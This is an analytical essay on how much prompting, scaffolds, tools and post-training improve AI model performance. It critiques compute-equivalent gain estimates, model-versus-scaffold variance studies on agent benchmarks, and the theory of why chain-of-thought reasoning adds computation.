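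The number also implies a model that nobody could have built. Matching even the smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, would take a plain counterpart trained with about 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP, some 2,000 times the survey's estimate for GPT-4. The largest PaLM had only 67 times the training compute of the smallest, so nearly all of the line is extrapolation. A straight line also predicts scores on a hard test poorly, because they tend to follow an S-shaped curve that stays near zero at first and then climbs. A line through the flat part will greatly overstate the compute needed for the climb.

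Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausibly high and blamed the straight-line assumption. Their summary table nevertheless lists gains of "over 2,000" on two maths tests, a figure that depends on that assumption. A smaller but more reliable gain of more than 67 comes from direct observation, since the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH.

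### What inflates the other figures

The figure for chain of thought depends heavily on the baseline. Davidson and colleagues took their gain of 9 from PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size. Better training would have raised the model's score without chain of thought, so the prompt would have added less. In an appendix, they repeated the calculation with newer Anthropic models on eight different tests, and the gain was only 1.2 to 2 on seven of the tests. These tests also involved less mathematics, so the baseline may not explain the whole drop.

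On the eighth test, a set of algebra problems, chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, but the calculated gain was 0.05, which would normally indicate serious harm. The formula gave this misleading result because the larger model scored lower than the smaller one when neither used chain of thought. A technique can therefore help a lot and still get a calculated gain close to zero or infinity, depending on how the two models score without it.

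The choice of benchmark also inflates the estimates. Researchers who invent a technique tend to test it where it does well, and they are more likely to include a larger model without the technique when theirs beats it. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged this bias, but their procedure added to it, because when a paper allowed several comparisons on one test, they normally kept the one with the highest gain.

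Many gains are also narrow. RETRO, which looks up similar passages in a database as it predicts text, had a gain of 43 on a set of Wikipedia articles and almost none on two other collections. Toolformer did not improve significantly at translation, even though it could call a translation system.

Gains can also change with the size of the model. Chain of thought and worked examples in the prompt usually help large models more than small ones. Fine-tuning may help large models less. Lifland and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, GPT-4 gains less from it than GPT-3.5 did. A gain measured on a small model in 2021 may therefore be too high or too low for a large model today.

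The InstructGPT estimate has several of these problems. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions, then trained it on human ratings of its answers. The fine-tuning improved the ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and the training on ratings added more than a further 130-fold increase would have. Davidson and colleagues multiplied these factors to get 3,900. The smallest InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters, so a 3,900-fold gain would make it equivalent to a plain model with about 5 trillion, but the largest model in the experiment had 175 billion. Only the factor of 130 lies within the range OpenAI tested. (A footnote in the survey gives 4 × 130 = 520.) The ratings also favor InstructGPT because it was trained to improve them. On many standard language tests, it did no better than GPT-3.

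Davidson and colleagues argued that individual estimates are noisy but informative in aggregate, and that a typical enhancement matches one or two orders of magnitude (OOMs) of extra pre-training. Averaging reduces random errors, but weak baselines and favourable benchmarks mostly bias the estimates upward. Some true gains will exceed the survey's lower bounds, which offsets part of this bias. The survey is good evidence that cheap techniques can greatly improve performance on the tasks they suit, but much weaker evidence about their average value across all tasks.

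### How the range became "5-30x"

Davidson and colleagues reported in the paper that most of the techniques had gains above 5 and many above 20. On the accompanying web page, they gave the typical gain as 5 to 30 times "for relevant benchmarks", although the page's subtitle has 5 to 20. Aschenbrenner then cited gains of 5 to 30 times "on many benchmarks".

The range fairly describes the middle of the survey's results. But "relevant" meant tests that a technique was supposed to help with, so "many" makes the gains sound broader than they were. Gains could also exceed the upper figure of 30, because the estimates behind it were mostly lower bounds.

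The range of 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs applies to one technique at a time. Reaching 4 OOMs, the upper end of Aschenbrenner's rough estimate for GPT-2 to GPT-4, would require combining several techniques without losing much of their individual value.

### Why the gains cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the largest gain in each row of the table above gives 20 × 13 × 9 × 10 × 26 × 3,900, or about 2.4 billion. That is more than 9 OOMs, at least 5 OOMs more than the growth in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. No model that used all six techniques has improved by close to that much.

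One reason is that the gains come from different tests. The 13 applies to question answering and the 26 to school mathematics, so their product doesn't describe any actual task. Even on a single test, techniques can fix the same errors. A calculator and written working both prevent arithmetic mistakes, so once one has prevented a mistake, the other adds nothing on that problem. Techniques can also interfere with each other, for example when the instructions for one take up space that another needs.

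Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns from combining techniques, because multiplying the individual gains would quickly give an extremely high total, but they found too few papers that tested techniques both separately and together. The best evidence in the survey comes from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming competitions. Its developers added six techniques one after another to a model with 1 billion parameters. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although it fell slightly at three of the six steps. Together the techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute by a factor of at least a little over 6. If the true value is close to that, each technique contributed a factor of about 1.35 on average.

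### SaferAI's attempt at a yearly trend

Lifland and colleagues extended the survey for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment. They wanted to know how much more dangerous an openly released or stolen model could become as people found new ways to enhance it. They needed a yearly rate for this, so they had to decide how the gains from different enhancements combine.

The survey first reduced each gain to its value on an "average task". For example, it put WebGPT's gain on question answering at 20 and multiplied it by two-fifths to get 8, because WebGPT seemed useful for about two of the five kinds of task of interest. This step is generous, because a technique equivalent to 20 times the compute on two-fifths of tasks, with no effect on the rest, has an average gain of only about 3 when averaged in orders of magnitude.

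They then gave each technique a "composability" between 0 and 1, which works as an exponent:

combined gain = larger gain × (smaller gain)^composability

With a composability of 1, two gains multiply fully, and with 0, the smaller one adds nothing. The survey assigned a gain of 26 to worked examples in the prompt, a gain of 3 to chain of thought, and a composability of 0.5 to the pair, for a combined gain of 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45. To combine the five types of enhancement, it ranked them from largest to smallest and discounted each more heavily than the one before, using a constant of 0.6. Its totals for late 2023 were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The discounted formula gives a combined gain of about 45,000, compared with about 860 million if the totals are multiplied.

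The resulting trend was 1 OOM a year. Aschenbrenner's rates for compute and algorithmic efficiency add up to the same figure, so on this estimate unhobbling would have contributed as much as both combined. But the trend depends heavily on the constant, which Lifland and colleagues chose by judgement. A constant of 0.3 lowers the trend to 0.6 OOMs a year, and 0.8 raises it to 1.6. Over four years, those rates compound to factors of about 250 and 2.5 million.

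They asked readers not to take the number too seriously and concluded that "current data is insufficient". Part of the trend came from people using more and more inference compute on enhancements. They had also missed some techniques, and guessed that the two errors roughly cancelled. They expected a limit to the gains, since no amount of enhancement is likely to make GPT-2 match GPT-4 at competitive programming. By the end of the project they thought compute-equivalent gain had serious flaws as a measure, and they tentatively recommended that future work track test scores directly.

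They checked composability directly only once, on HotpotQA, a test whose questions require several pieces of information. They estimated a gain of 4 for ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions such as searches, and 400 for LATS. They had assumed that LATS made ReAct redundant, but the two together had a gain of about 1,850, more than the 1,600 from multiplying their separate gains. All three figures assume a straight line through the scores of just two models, so they are very uncertain, but they suggest that some techniques combine without loss.

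### Controlled tests of combinations in 2026

The HotpotQA figures also make tests that report only scores easier to use. On a straight-line scale, multiplying gains is the same as adding points. ReAct added 9 points, LATS added 39, and the two together added 49. Composability is then the share of the points a technique adds on its own that it still adds when another technique is already in place.

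The cleanest measurement comes from *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026), which tested every combination of three tools. GPT-5.2 translated 400 graduate-level theorems from ordinary mathematical English into Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. The tools were a smaller model specialised in such translations, a search tool for looking up definitions, and feedback from the Lean compiler, which reports errors in the code. A translation counted as correct if it compiled and a grading model judged that it kept the theorem's meaning.

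| Tools available | Correct translations | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | |
| Specialised translator | 24.5% | 4.75 |
| Search | 33% | 13.25 |
| Translator and search | 36% | 16.25 |
| Compiler feedback | 61.25% | 41.5 |
| Feedback and translator | 58.75% | 39 |
| Feedback and search | 62% | 42.25 |
| All three | 60.5% | 40.75 |

The separate gains add up to 59.5 points, but the three tools together added 40.75, slightly less than compiler feedback alone. The 100% limit on scores doesn't explain the shortfall, because the full sum would have brought the score to only about 79%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to overlap. The compiler's error messages reveal much of what the search tool would find, since both draw on the same library of definitions.

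Part of the shortfall comes from the experiment's design. Without tools, the model got a single attempt, but with any tool it could also work in several steps, so the sum counts the benefit of the extra steps three times. The effect is probably small, because the translator and the extra steps together added less than 5 points.

Search added 13.25 points without feedback but only 0.75 once feedback was available, a composability of about 0.06. The translator's composability was negative, though its loss of 2.5 points is only ten theorems and may be chance. A technique that adds almost no ability can still save some work, as search did here by reducing the model's compiler calls by 27% to 30%.

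These results also show that a technique's value depends on what else is in use. Search added 13.25 points when it was the only tool, but removing it from the full set lowered the score by only 1.75. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the result of removing a component holds only for the configuration it was removed from. In *Harness^2* (2026), a better scaffold raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score on a set of work tasks from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing the scaffold's stored procedures, or "skills", lowered the score to 75.5, and removing the prompt-related parts lowered it to 79.3. Both groups contributed, but these removals do not establish that their effects can be added together.

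Some scaffold components lower performance. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added components one at a time to a basic scaffold for ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can write whole programs from scratch. With Qwen3.7-Max, file-handling tools raised the score by 4.57 points and specialised helper agents raised it by 5.91. Compressing the record of earlier work lowered it by 4.86, apparently because the model lost details that it needed later. All the components together added 7.37 points, more than any one alone but less than the two best gains combined (10.48). This difference doesn't prove that the helpful components overlapped, because the full scaffold also included the harmful ones. The pattern was the same with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

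The same change can even help with one scaffold and hurt with another. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), removing the tool descriptions and accompanying instructions lowered average accuracy in three of four comparisons with one scaffold and raised it in three of four with another. In one of these comparisons, the model Kimi had four attempts at each of 30 competition math problems. It was right in 116 of 120 attempts without the tools and 104 with them, but it solved only 29 of the problems at least once without the tools and all 30 with them.

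## Tests that separate the model from its scaffold

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that varied a model's training and its scaffold separately. METR tested agents on 195 tasks, such as repairing a broken server, building a simple web service and answering hard science questions with a browser. The agents used several versions of GPT-4 and four increasingly complex scaffolds.

The simplest scaffold let the model run system commands and Python code. The second did the same through OpenAI's chat format. A third added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. In the most complex scaffold, the model also proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one.

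| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | simplest, with an example of an agent at work | 5 ± 2% |
| June 2023 release | simplest | 30 ± 6% |
| June 2023 release | most complex | 38 ± 6% |

OpenAI's post-training added 25 points, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most complex scaffold. METR's own tools, prompts and reward model added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent.

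Aschenbrenner cited the same results three months later as one series: 5% with the base model, 20% with GPT-4 as OpenAI first released it, and nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and scaffolds. All of this is unhobbling by his definition, but the last step combines about 10 points from OpenAI's later training with 8 from METR's own work. Changes to the model's weights produced about three-quarters of the total gain. The distinction also matters because anyone with access to a model can write a scaffold, while the post-training was done by OpenAI.

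Both numbers are uncertain. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so 5% may understate what it could do, and the measured gain from post-training may be too large. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface and left out several obvious techniques, so a more determined team might have added more than 8 points. A badly chosen scaffold can also hurt performance. Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

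### Dividing an agent's ability

METR studied a handful of agents. Public leaderboards cover many more, but each entry combines a model with a scaffold and reports one score. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, separated the two with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. In simplified form, the model is

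log-odds of success = ability − difficulty of the task

ability = model + scaffold + pair

Log-odds are another way to write a probability. A value of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. The "pair" term covers any effect of combining a particular model and scaffold beyond their separate effects, such as when a scaffold's tools suit one company's models better than another's.

Suppose a strong model adds 1.5 to an agent's ability and a good scaffold adds 0.5, but a slight mismatch between them subtracts 0.3. The agent's ability is then 1.7. On a task of difficulty 0.7, its log-odds of success are 1, which is a 73% chance.

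Bulut estimated how much each term varies between agents, as a share of the total variance in ability. The data came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks in a computer terminal. The brackets show the intervals Bulut calculated for two of the analyses.

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
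| SWE-bench Verified, 35 crossed runs | 81% (54–93) | 14% (2–39) | 5% (2–14) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% (82–93) | 8% (4–14) | 4% (2–6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 crossed runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The scaffold share of 38% in the top row is unreliable. Of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified, 93 appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds have run only one model. If a company enters its own model in its own scaffold and neither appears anywhere else, the score doesn't show how much each contributed. For such entries, the calculation divides the credit mostly by its built-in assumptions about how models and scaffolds vary.

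Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the crossed runs, where every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. This left only 10 models and 10 scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, so the intervals are wide. The scaffold share could be as low as 2% or as high as 39%, and a statistical test could not rule out that scaffolds made no separate contribution.

The Terminal-Bench figures are more reliable because more than half of the models appear in several scaffolds, most runs include five attempts at each task, and the Terminal-Bench team ran many models in one reference scaffold, Terminus 2. Bulut estimated the strength of 25 models from their results in other scaffolds and compared the estimates with their Terminus 2 results. The correlation was 0.95, so a model that does well in some scaffolds usually does well in another.

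The pair term is small but sensitive to errors in the data. Two SWE-bench runs had faulty files that marked all or most of their tasks as failures, and including them would have multiplied the pair variance by more than five. Even after Bulut removed them, the term mixed real differences in the fit between model and scaffold with chance and unrecorded changes, such as a new version of a scaffold under an old name.

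### What the 81% covers

The model term includes everything a developer trains into the weights, from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Aschenbrenner would count much of that as unhobbling. Unlike METR's work on GPT-4, the leaderboards do not separate a base model from its post-training, so a model share of 81% is not evidence against unhobbling in his sense, though it does count against the narrower idea that most differences between agents come from the software around the model.

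Variance is also a squared quantity, so comparing variances exaggerates the practical gap between models and scaffolds. In the crossed SWE-bench runs, the variance between models is six times the variance between scaffolds, but the standard deviation, a measure of the typical difference from average, is about two and a half times as large. If an average agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise that to about 72%, and a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 91%. On Terminal-Bench, a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise it to about 62%. Scaffolds can therefore account for only 8% or 14% of the variance and still make a difference that any user would notice.

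Researchers can also run each model in each scaffold themselves instead of relying on what companies submit. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific domains, and measured each model's reasoning ability with a separate set of questions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, the kind and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

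The 1.5% partly reflects the choice of scaffolds. Both were basic loops in which the model calls a tool, receives the result and continues, while the models ranged from GPT-4o (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). Two similar scaffolds will produce little variance, however much a better one might help. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports a broader comparison of five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks, in which the model also explained more than the design, although the design still mattered for any given model.

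Ríos-García and colleagues found stronger evidence of a limit when they gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful attempt. One or two steps improved results on a routine task, predicting properties with machine learning. On harder tasks, such as identifying an unknown molecule from its spectra, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. A realistic scaffold couldn't give that much help, since nobody has the solution to a new problem in advance.

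### How far a scaffold can move a score

Scaffolds look much more important in the results for individual models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined the same SWE-bench leaderboard and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 issues depending on which of nine scaffolds it used, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The median range for models with at least two scaffolds was 15.6 points, while the top thirty entries on the whole leaderboard were only 8.8 points apart.

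A range of 30 points is compatible with a scaffold share of 14%. The range depends only on the best and worst scaffolds, and it tends to grow as people try more of them. If scaffold effects follow a bell curve, the best and worst of nine will typically be about three standard deviations apart. With Bulut's estimate for SWE-bench, a gap that large could raise the chance of solving a task from 20% to 80%. Scaffolds can therefore make a large difference to one model even though the differences between models are larger on a leaderboard that runs from 2023 to 2026.

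Part of the range also comes from variation between submissions that use a scaffold under the same name. When teams submitted the same model and scaffold more than once, the results differed by a median of 5.4 points. In three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an agent from the software company EPAM solved 198, 277 and 314 issues. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that a scaffold changes between submissions even when its name stays the same.

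The best scaffold for one model may be a poor choice for another. In Bulut's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with the EPAM agent, solving 53% of issues, but GPT-4o solved only 26% with it, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger reversal on CORE-Bench v1.1, where agents must reproduce the results of 39 scientific papers from their code and data. The reasoning settings vary slightly between the scaffolds.

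| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The model developer's own | 94.9% | 92.3% |
| OpenCode | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.3% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared far better than GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 was ahead by one task in the other scaffolds. The run records help explain GPT-5.4's low score in CORE-Agent, where it read answers from images of charts 56% of the time, compared with 1% in OpenAI's own scaffold. Across the agents tested, this method worked only about half the time when an agent used it after giving up on the original code. GPT-5.4 could solve each task in at least one scaffold. This is a handicap in the strict sense, because changing the software restored performance without any training.

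*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument by comparing five leading open-source scaffolds that all used GPT-4o. Of 300 software issues, 147 were solved by the best scaffold, 184 by at least one of the five, and only 52 by all five. The paper concludes that the best scaffold missed 37 issues that the model could solve.

The 37 may include a fair amount of luck. Five scaffolds give the model five attempts at each issue, and a model can solve different issues on two runs in the same scaffold. A better control would be to run the best scaffold five times and count the issues solved at least once. Only the remaining difference would show what the variety of scaffolds contributed.

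Hao and colleagues found a clearer example, a small fault in the records of agents working on SWE-bench. The agents often saved their changes in a way that left the final submission empty. Adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%. The check only ensured that work the agents had already done reached the grader.

In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 studied the failures of GPT-5 mini and rewrote its scaffold. With the new scaffold, GPT-5 mini averaged 66.15 across thirteen sets of tasks, compared with 59.29 with simple chain-of-thought prompting. When GPT-5 mini rewrote the scaffold itself, the result did not beat human designs in most fields. Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore have written some of its own knowledge into the instructions and tools, in which case part of the gain did not come from ability that GPT-5 mini already had.

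### Agents that stop too early

In a June 2026 experiment, general changes to the prompt and scaffold roughly doubled the scores of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had to develop a prompt that would produce poems a hidden judge liked, and it could request a limited number of ratings along the way. The researchers told it that near-perfect scores were possible and gave it general advice on how to search. Whenever it tried to finish, they started a fresh copy with its notes and files.

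Adding one statement that the task was learnable tripled the score of an agent based on GPT-5.5, from 0.133 to 0.412 on the experiment's scale. Telling an agent to work harder helped much less. In 13 of 15 such runs, the agent wrote that it had run out of improvements, and on average more than half of its ratings were unused.

The weights never changed, so this is strong evidence that agents can leave ability unused on open-ended tasks. But the prompt told the agents that a near-perfect solution existed, which people working on a real research problem usually don't know. The changes also made the agents use more inference compute. With a smaller allowance of ratings, the versions that regularly cleared or shortened the agent's working record used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the version with only the new prompt.

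Rodionov tested a smaller intervention on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules an agent must discover by playing. He changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it had difficulty. A script then reminded the agent of the goal and told it to continue. The average score rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The same change had small, mixed effects on Terminal-Bench. The game runs also cost more with the change, so the higher scores may come partly from additional computation.

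Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also differ between setups. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize, which runs the test, as giving a score of 70.3% with the standard setup.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses results for the preceding model to explain the difference between a standard harness and an adapted one. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one.

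Extra computation does not explain this gap, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness. The standard harness discards work that the model would otherwise build on, and much of the 37-point difference probably comes from that loss. ARC Prize reports both scores, one to compare all models under the same minimal conditions and the other to show what each can do with its developer's own features.

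### Why a share of variance is not a share of progress

Models could explain most of the differences between agents even if scaffolds had produced much of the improvement since 2023. Similarly, genes explain most of the differences in height between adults in a rich country today, but average height rose during the twentieth century mainly because of better food and health, while genes barely changed.

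Suppose no agent could run code in 2023, every agent can in 2026, and this raises every score by 20 points. The new tool has contributed 20 points of progress, but it explains none of the variance between agents in 2026, because they all have it. Conversely, if a company releases a small model and a large one on the same day, the gap between their scores adds to the variance between models even though no time has passed.

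The SWE-bench runs span about three years, so their variance mixes differences between old and new agents with differences between agents of the same age. Teams also choose models and scaffolds together. If the best engineers get early access to the best models, some of their skill will appear as a strength of the model. Bulut therefore treats none of the estimated effects as causal.

Measuring progress requires running both the old and new models in both the old and new scaffolds. In an invented example, the total improvement is 55 percentage points, from 20% to 75%.

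| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 50% | 75% |

If the developer upgrades the model first, the model adds 30 points and the scaffold then adds 25. If the developer upgrades the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 10 points and the model then adds 45. The 15-point difference arises because the new model makes better use of the new scaffold than the old one does. Researchers can report those 15 points separately or divide them equally, which gives 37.5 points to the model and 17.5 to the scaffold.

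METR followed only one of these routes. It measured the gain from post-training in the simplest scaffold, then improved the scaffold for the trained model. It never ran the base model in the most complex scaffold, so its split of 25 and 8 points might have been different if it had improved the scaffold first.

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the full comparison. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of retaining reasoning and condensing conversations on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, Sol's must have started at about 33% or less. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, so the newer model added at least about 29 points without the two settings. The adapted harness added another 37 points. Both contributions were large, although OpenAI and ARC Prize ran separate tests and the standard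 harness is a deliberately minimal design rather than an old one.

These results also show how a test can stop measuring the model's contribution. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose from 62.7% to 70.3% with the standard harness but only from 99.9% to 100% with the adapted one. Anyone who looked only at the adapted scores would think the model had hardly improved.

Sometimes the boundary between model and scaffold is unclear. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on a public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with an openly available model on a single graphics card. The agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs as it played. But the work also included compressing the model and training it on records of the agent's own behaviour, and one selected entry switched to weights from reinforcement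 learning after six hours. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices. Researchers who compared only an old scaffold with a new one would have to decide which of these changes belonged to the scaffold.

Liu and colleagues write that running the same scaffolds with the same models under one testing system would be decisive, but that no one has done this yet. Such a comparison would need many tasks. They estimate that if each agent gets a separate sample of tasks, two agents must differ by about 17 points for a 100-task test to detect the difference reliably, or by about 8 points for a 500-task test. By the same arithmetic, the threshold for METR's 195 tasks is about 13 points. METR gave every agent the same tasks, which can reduce the number needed, but it could still have missed a real gain of 8 points.

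The experiment would also have to hold inference compute constant, or else a scaffold could score higher just by making more attempts. Engineers would need to spend similar effort adapting each scaffold to each model. METR developed its techniques mainly for GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which may have understated what the older model could do. To measure unhobbling as Aschenbrenner defined it, researchers would also need the base version of every model, which the developers of the strongest models rarely make available.

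## Whether thinking step by step reveals ability or adds it

Chain of thought is a good test of the claim that models' limits are artificial, because it can improve a model's answers without changing the weights or adding a tool. If a model solves more problems just by writing out its steps, it may have had the ability all along. But writing out the steps also lets the model do more computation, which could add an ability.

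### The prompting experiments of 2022

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved word problems in the prompt before each new one. The standard prompt gave only the question and answer for each example, while the chain-of-thought prompt added a few sentences of working before the answer. The researchers wrote the working by hand and used the same eight examples for most of their arithmetic tests.

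Thinking step by step raised the 540-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. The gain was larger on harder problems and tiny or negative on problems that take a single step.

Chain of thought began to help only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote out reasoning that was "fluent but illogical" and scored lower than when they answered directly, so they lacked whatever ability the prompt released in the large models.

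Wei and colleagues also tried to find out why the working helped. When models instead wrote a row of dots before the answer, as long as the equation the problem required, they scored about the same as with no working. Putting the working after the answer, where it could not affect the result but could still bring relevant knowledge into the prompt, didn't help either. Writing only an equation helped with one-step and two-step problems but not much with GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is the hard part.

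Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and used a second prompt to get the final answer. The table shows some of their results with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

| Test | Direct answer | With the added sentence |
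|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| SingleEq (easier arithmetic) | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The sentence "Let's think step by step" contains no mathematics, yet adding it to the prompt raised the GSM8K score far more than eight solved examples without working, which raised it only to 15.6%. The same sentence raised PaLM's score from 12.5% to 43.0%. Kojima and colleagues took such results as a hint that the models had untapped abilities.

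Some of their gains came from a poor baseline. On StrategyQA, a test of yes-or-no questions, the sentence raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when the researchers used a different phrase to get the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without the sentence and 52.3% with it. Guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% mostly reflects answers in the wrong form. The GSM8K result does not have this problem, since the second phrase gave almost the same scores as the first (12.5% without the sentence and 40.5% with it).

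### Asking for steps and having them

Small models now gain a great deal from chain of thought. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 23.1% on GSM8K without written steps and 91.1% with them. Small models in 2022 therefore lacked something that later training taught them, and their size was not the real barrier.

The same training has made the prompt "Let's think step by step" nearly redundant, because modern models write out their working even when nobody asks. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that, for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, the prompt helps much less than it did for Kojima and colleagues.

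This habit makes it difficult to measure how much written reasoning helps. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in writing when it was supposed to answer directly. When they told 29 open-weight models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time. With chain of thought, the most accurate of the 36 models they tested scored 2.7 points higher than when asked to answer directly, but 16.0 points higher than when forced to. In about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline changed which model gained more.

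The smaller figure measures the gain from asking a model to reason in steps, and the larger one measures the gain from the steps themselves. Developers have largely removed the need to ask by training models to reason without a request. The gain from the steps persists, and a badly worded prompt doesn't explain it.

### Why writing adds computation

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, so a longer question adds parallel work but no sequential stages. A model with 100 layers has 100 stages to choose its next token. Each token it writes is then fed into the bottom of the stack, where the next pass can build on it. Over 50 tokens, a calculation could run through as many as 5,000 stages, each depending on the one before.

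This also explains why the row of dots did not help. A dot carries almost no information about the problem from the model's last layer back to its first, so the extra passes cannot build on one another. Wei and colleagues concluded that extra computation does not by itself explain the gain. But their test rules out only extra parallel computation as the explanation, because dots add hardly any serial computation.

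Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much the written steps can add. Their main result compares a transformer with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If n is the length of the input and CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens, then, ignoring logarithmic factors on the right,

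TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The left half means that whatever a Turing machine can do in t steps, some transformer can do by writing t tokens. The proof has the transformer write out the machine's moves one at a time. The right half sets a limit, because a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in about t² + n² steps. So the number of tokens matters in much the same way as running time does for an ordinary program.

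| Written steps | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that suit a fixed number of parallel stages |
| About log n | about 10 | Slightly more at most, and still not whether a route connects two points in a one-way network |
| About n | about 1,000 | Anything that requires tracking one of a fixed number of states |
| About n² | about 1,000,000 | Whether a route connects two points in a one-way network |
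| Any power of n | varies | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

Suppose someone lines up five different cups, swaps pairs of them many times and asks for the final order. There are only 120 possible orders, and each swap turns one into another, so a model that writes down the new order after every swap has little to do at each step. A transformer that answers at once has to work out the combined effect of all the swaps in a fixed number of layers. If there are enough swaps, no choice of weights will let it do this reliably.

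The network may be able to carry out one swap, but it has no hidden ability to answer the long question at once that a prompt could reveal. Writing out the steps gives it a record of the current order and another pass through the layers for each further swap. "Latent ability" is a fair description of the single swap, but the answer also depends on the computation that the written steps add.

The proof that a transformer needs the steps depends on conjectures that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the usual design. They show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never produce them. If the number of steps grows as a high power of n, running them would also take too much computation to be practical.

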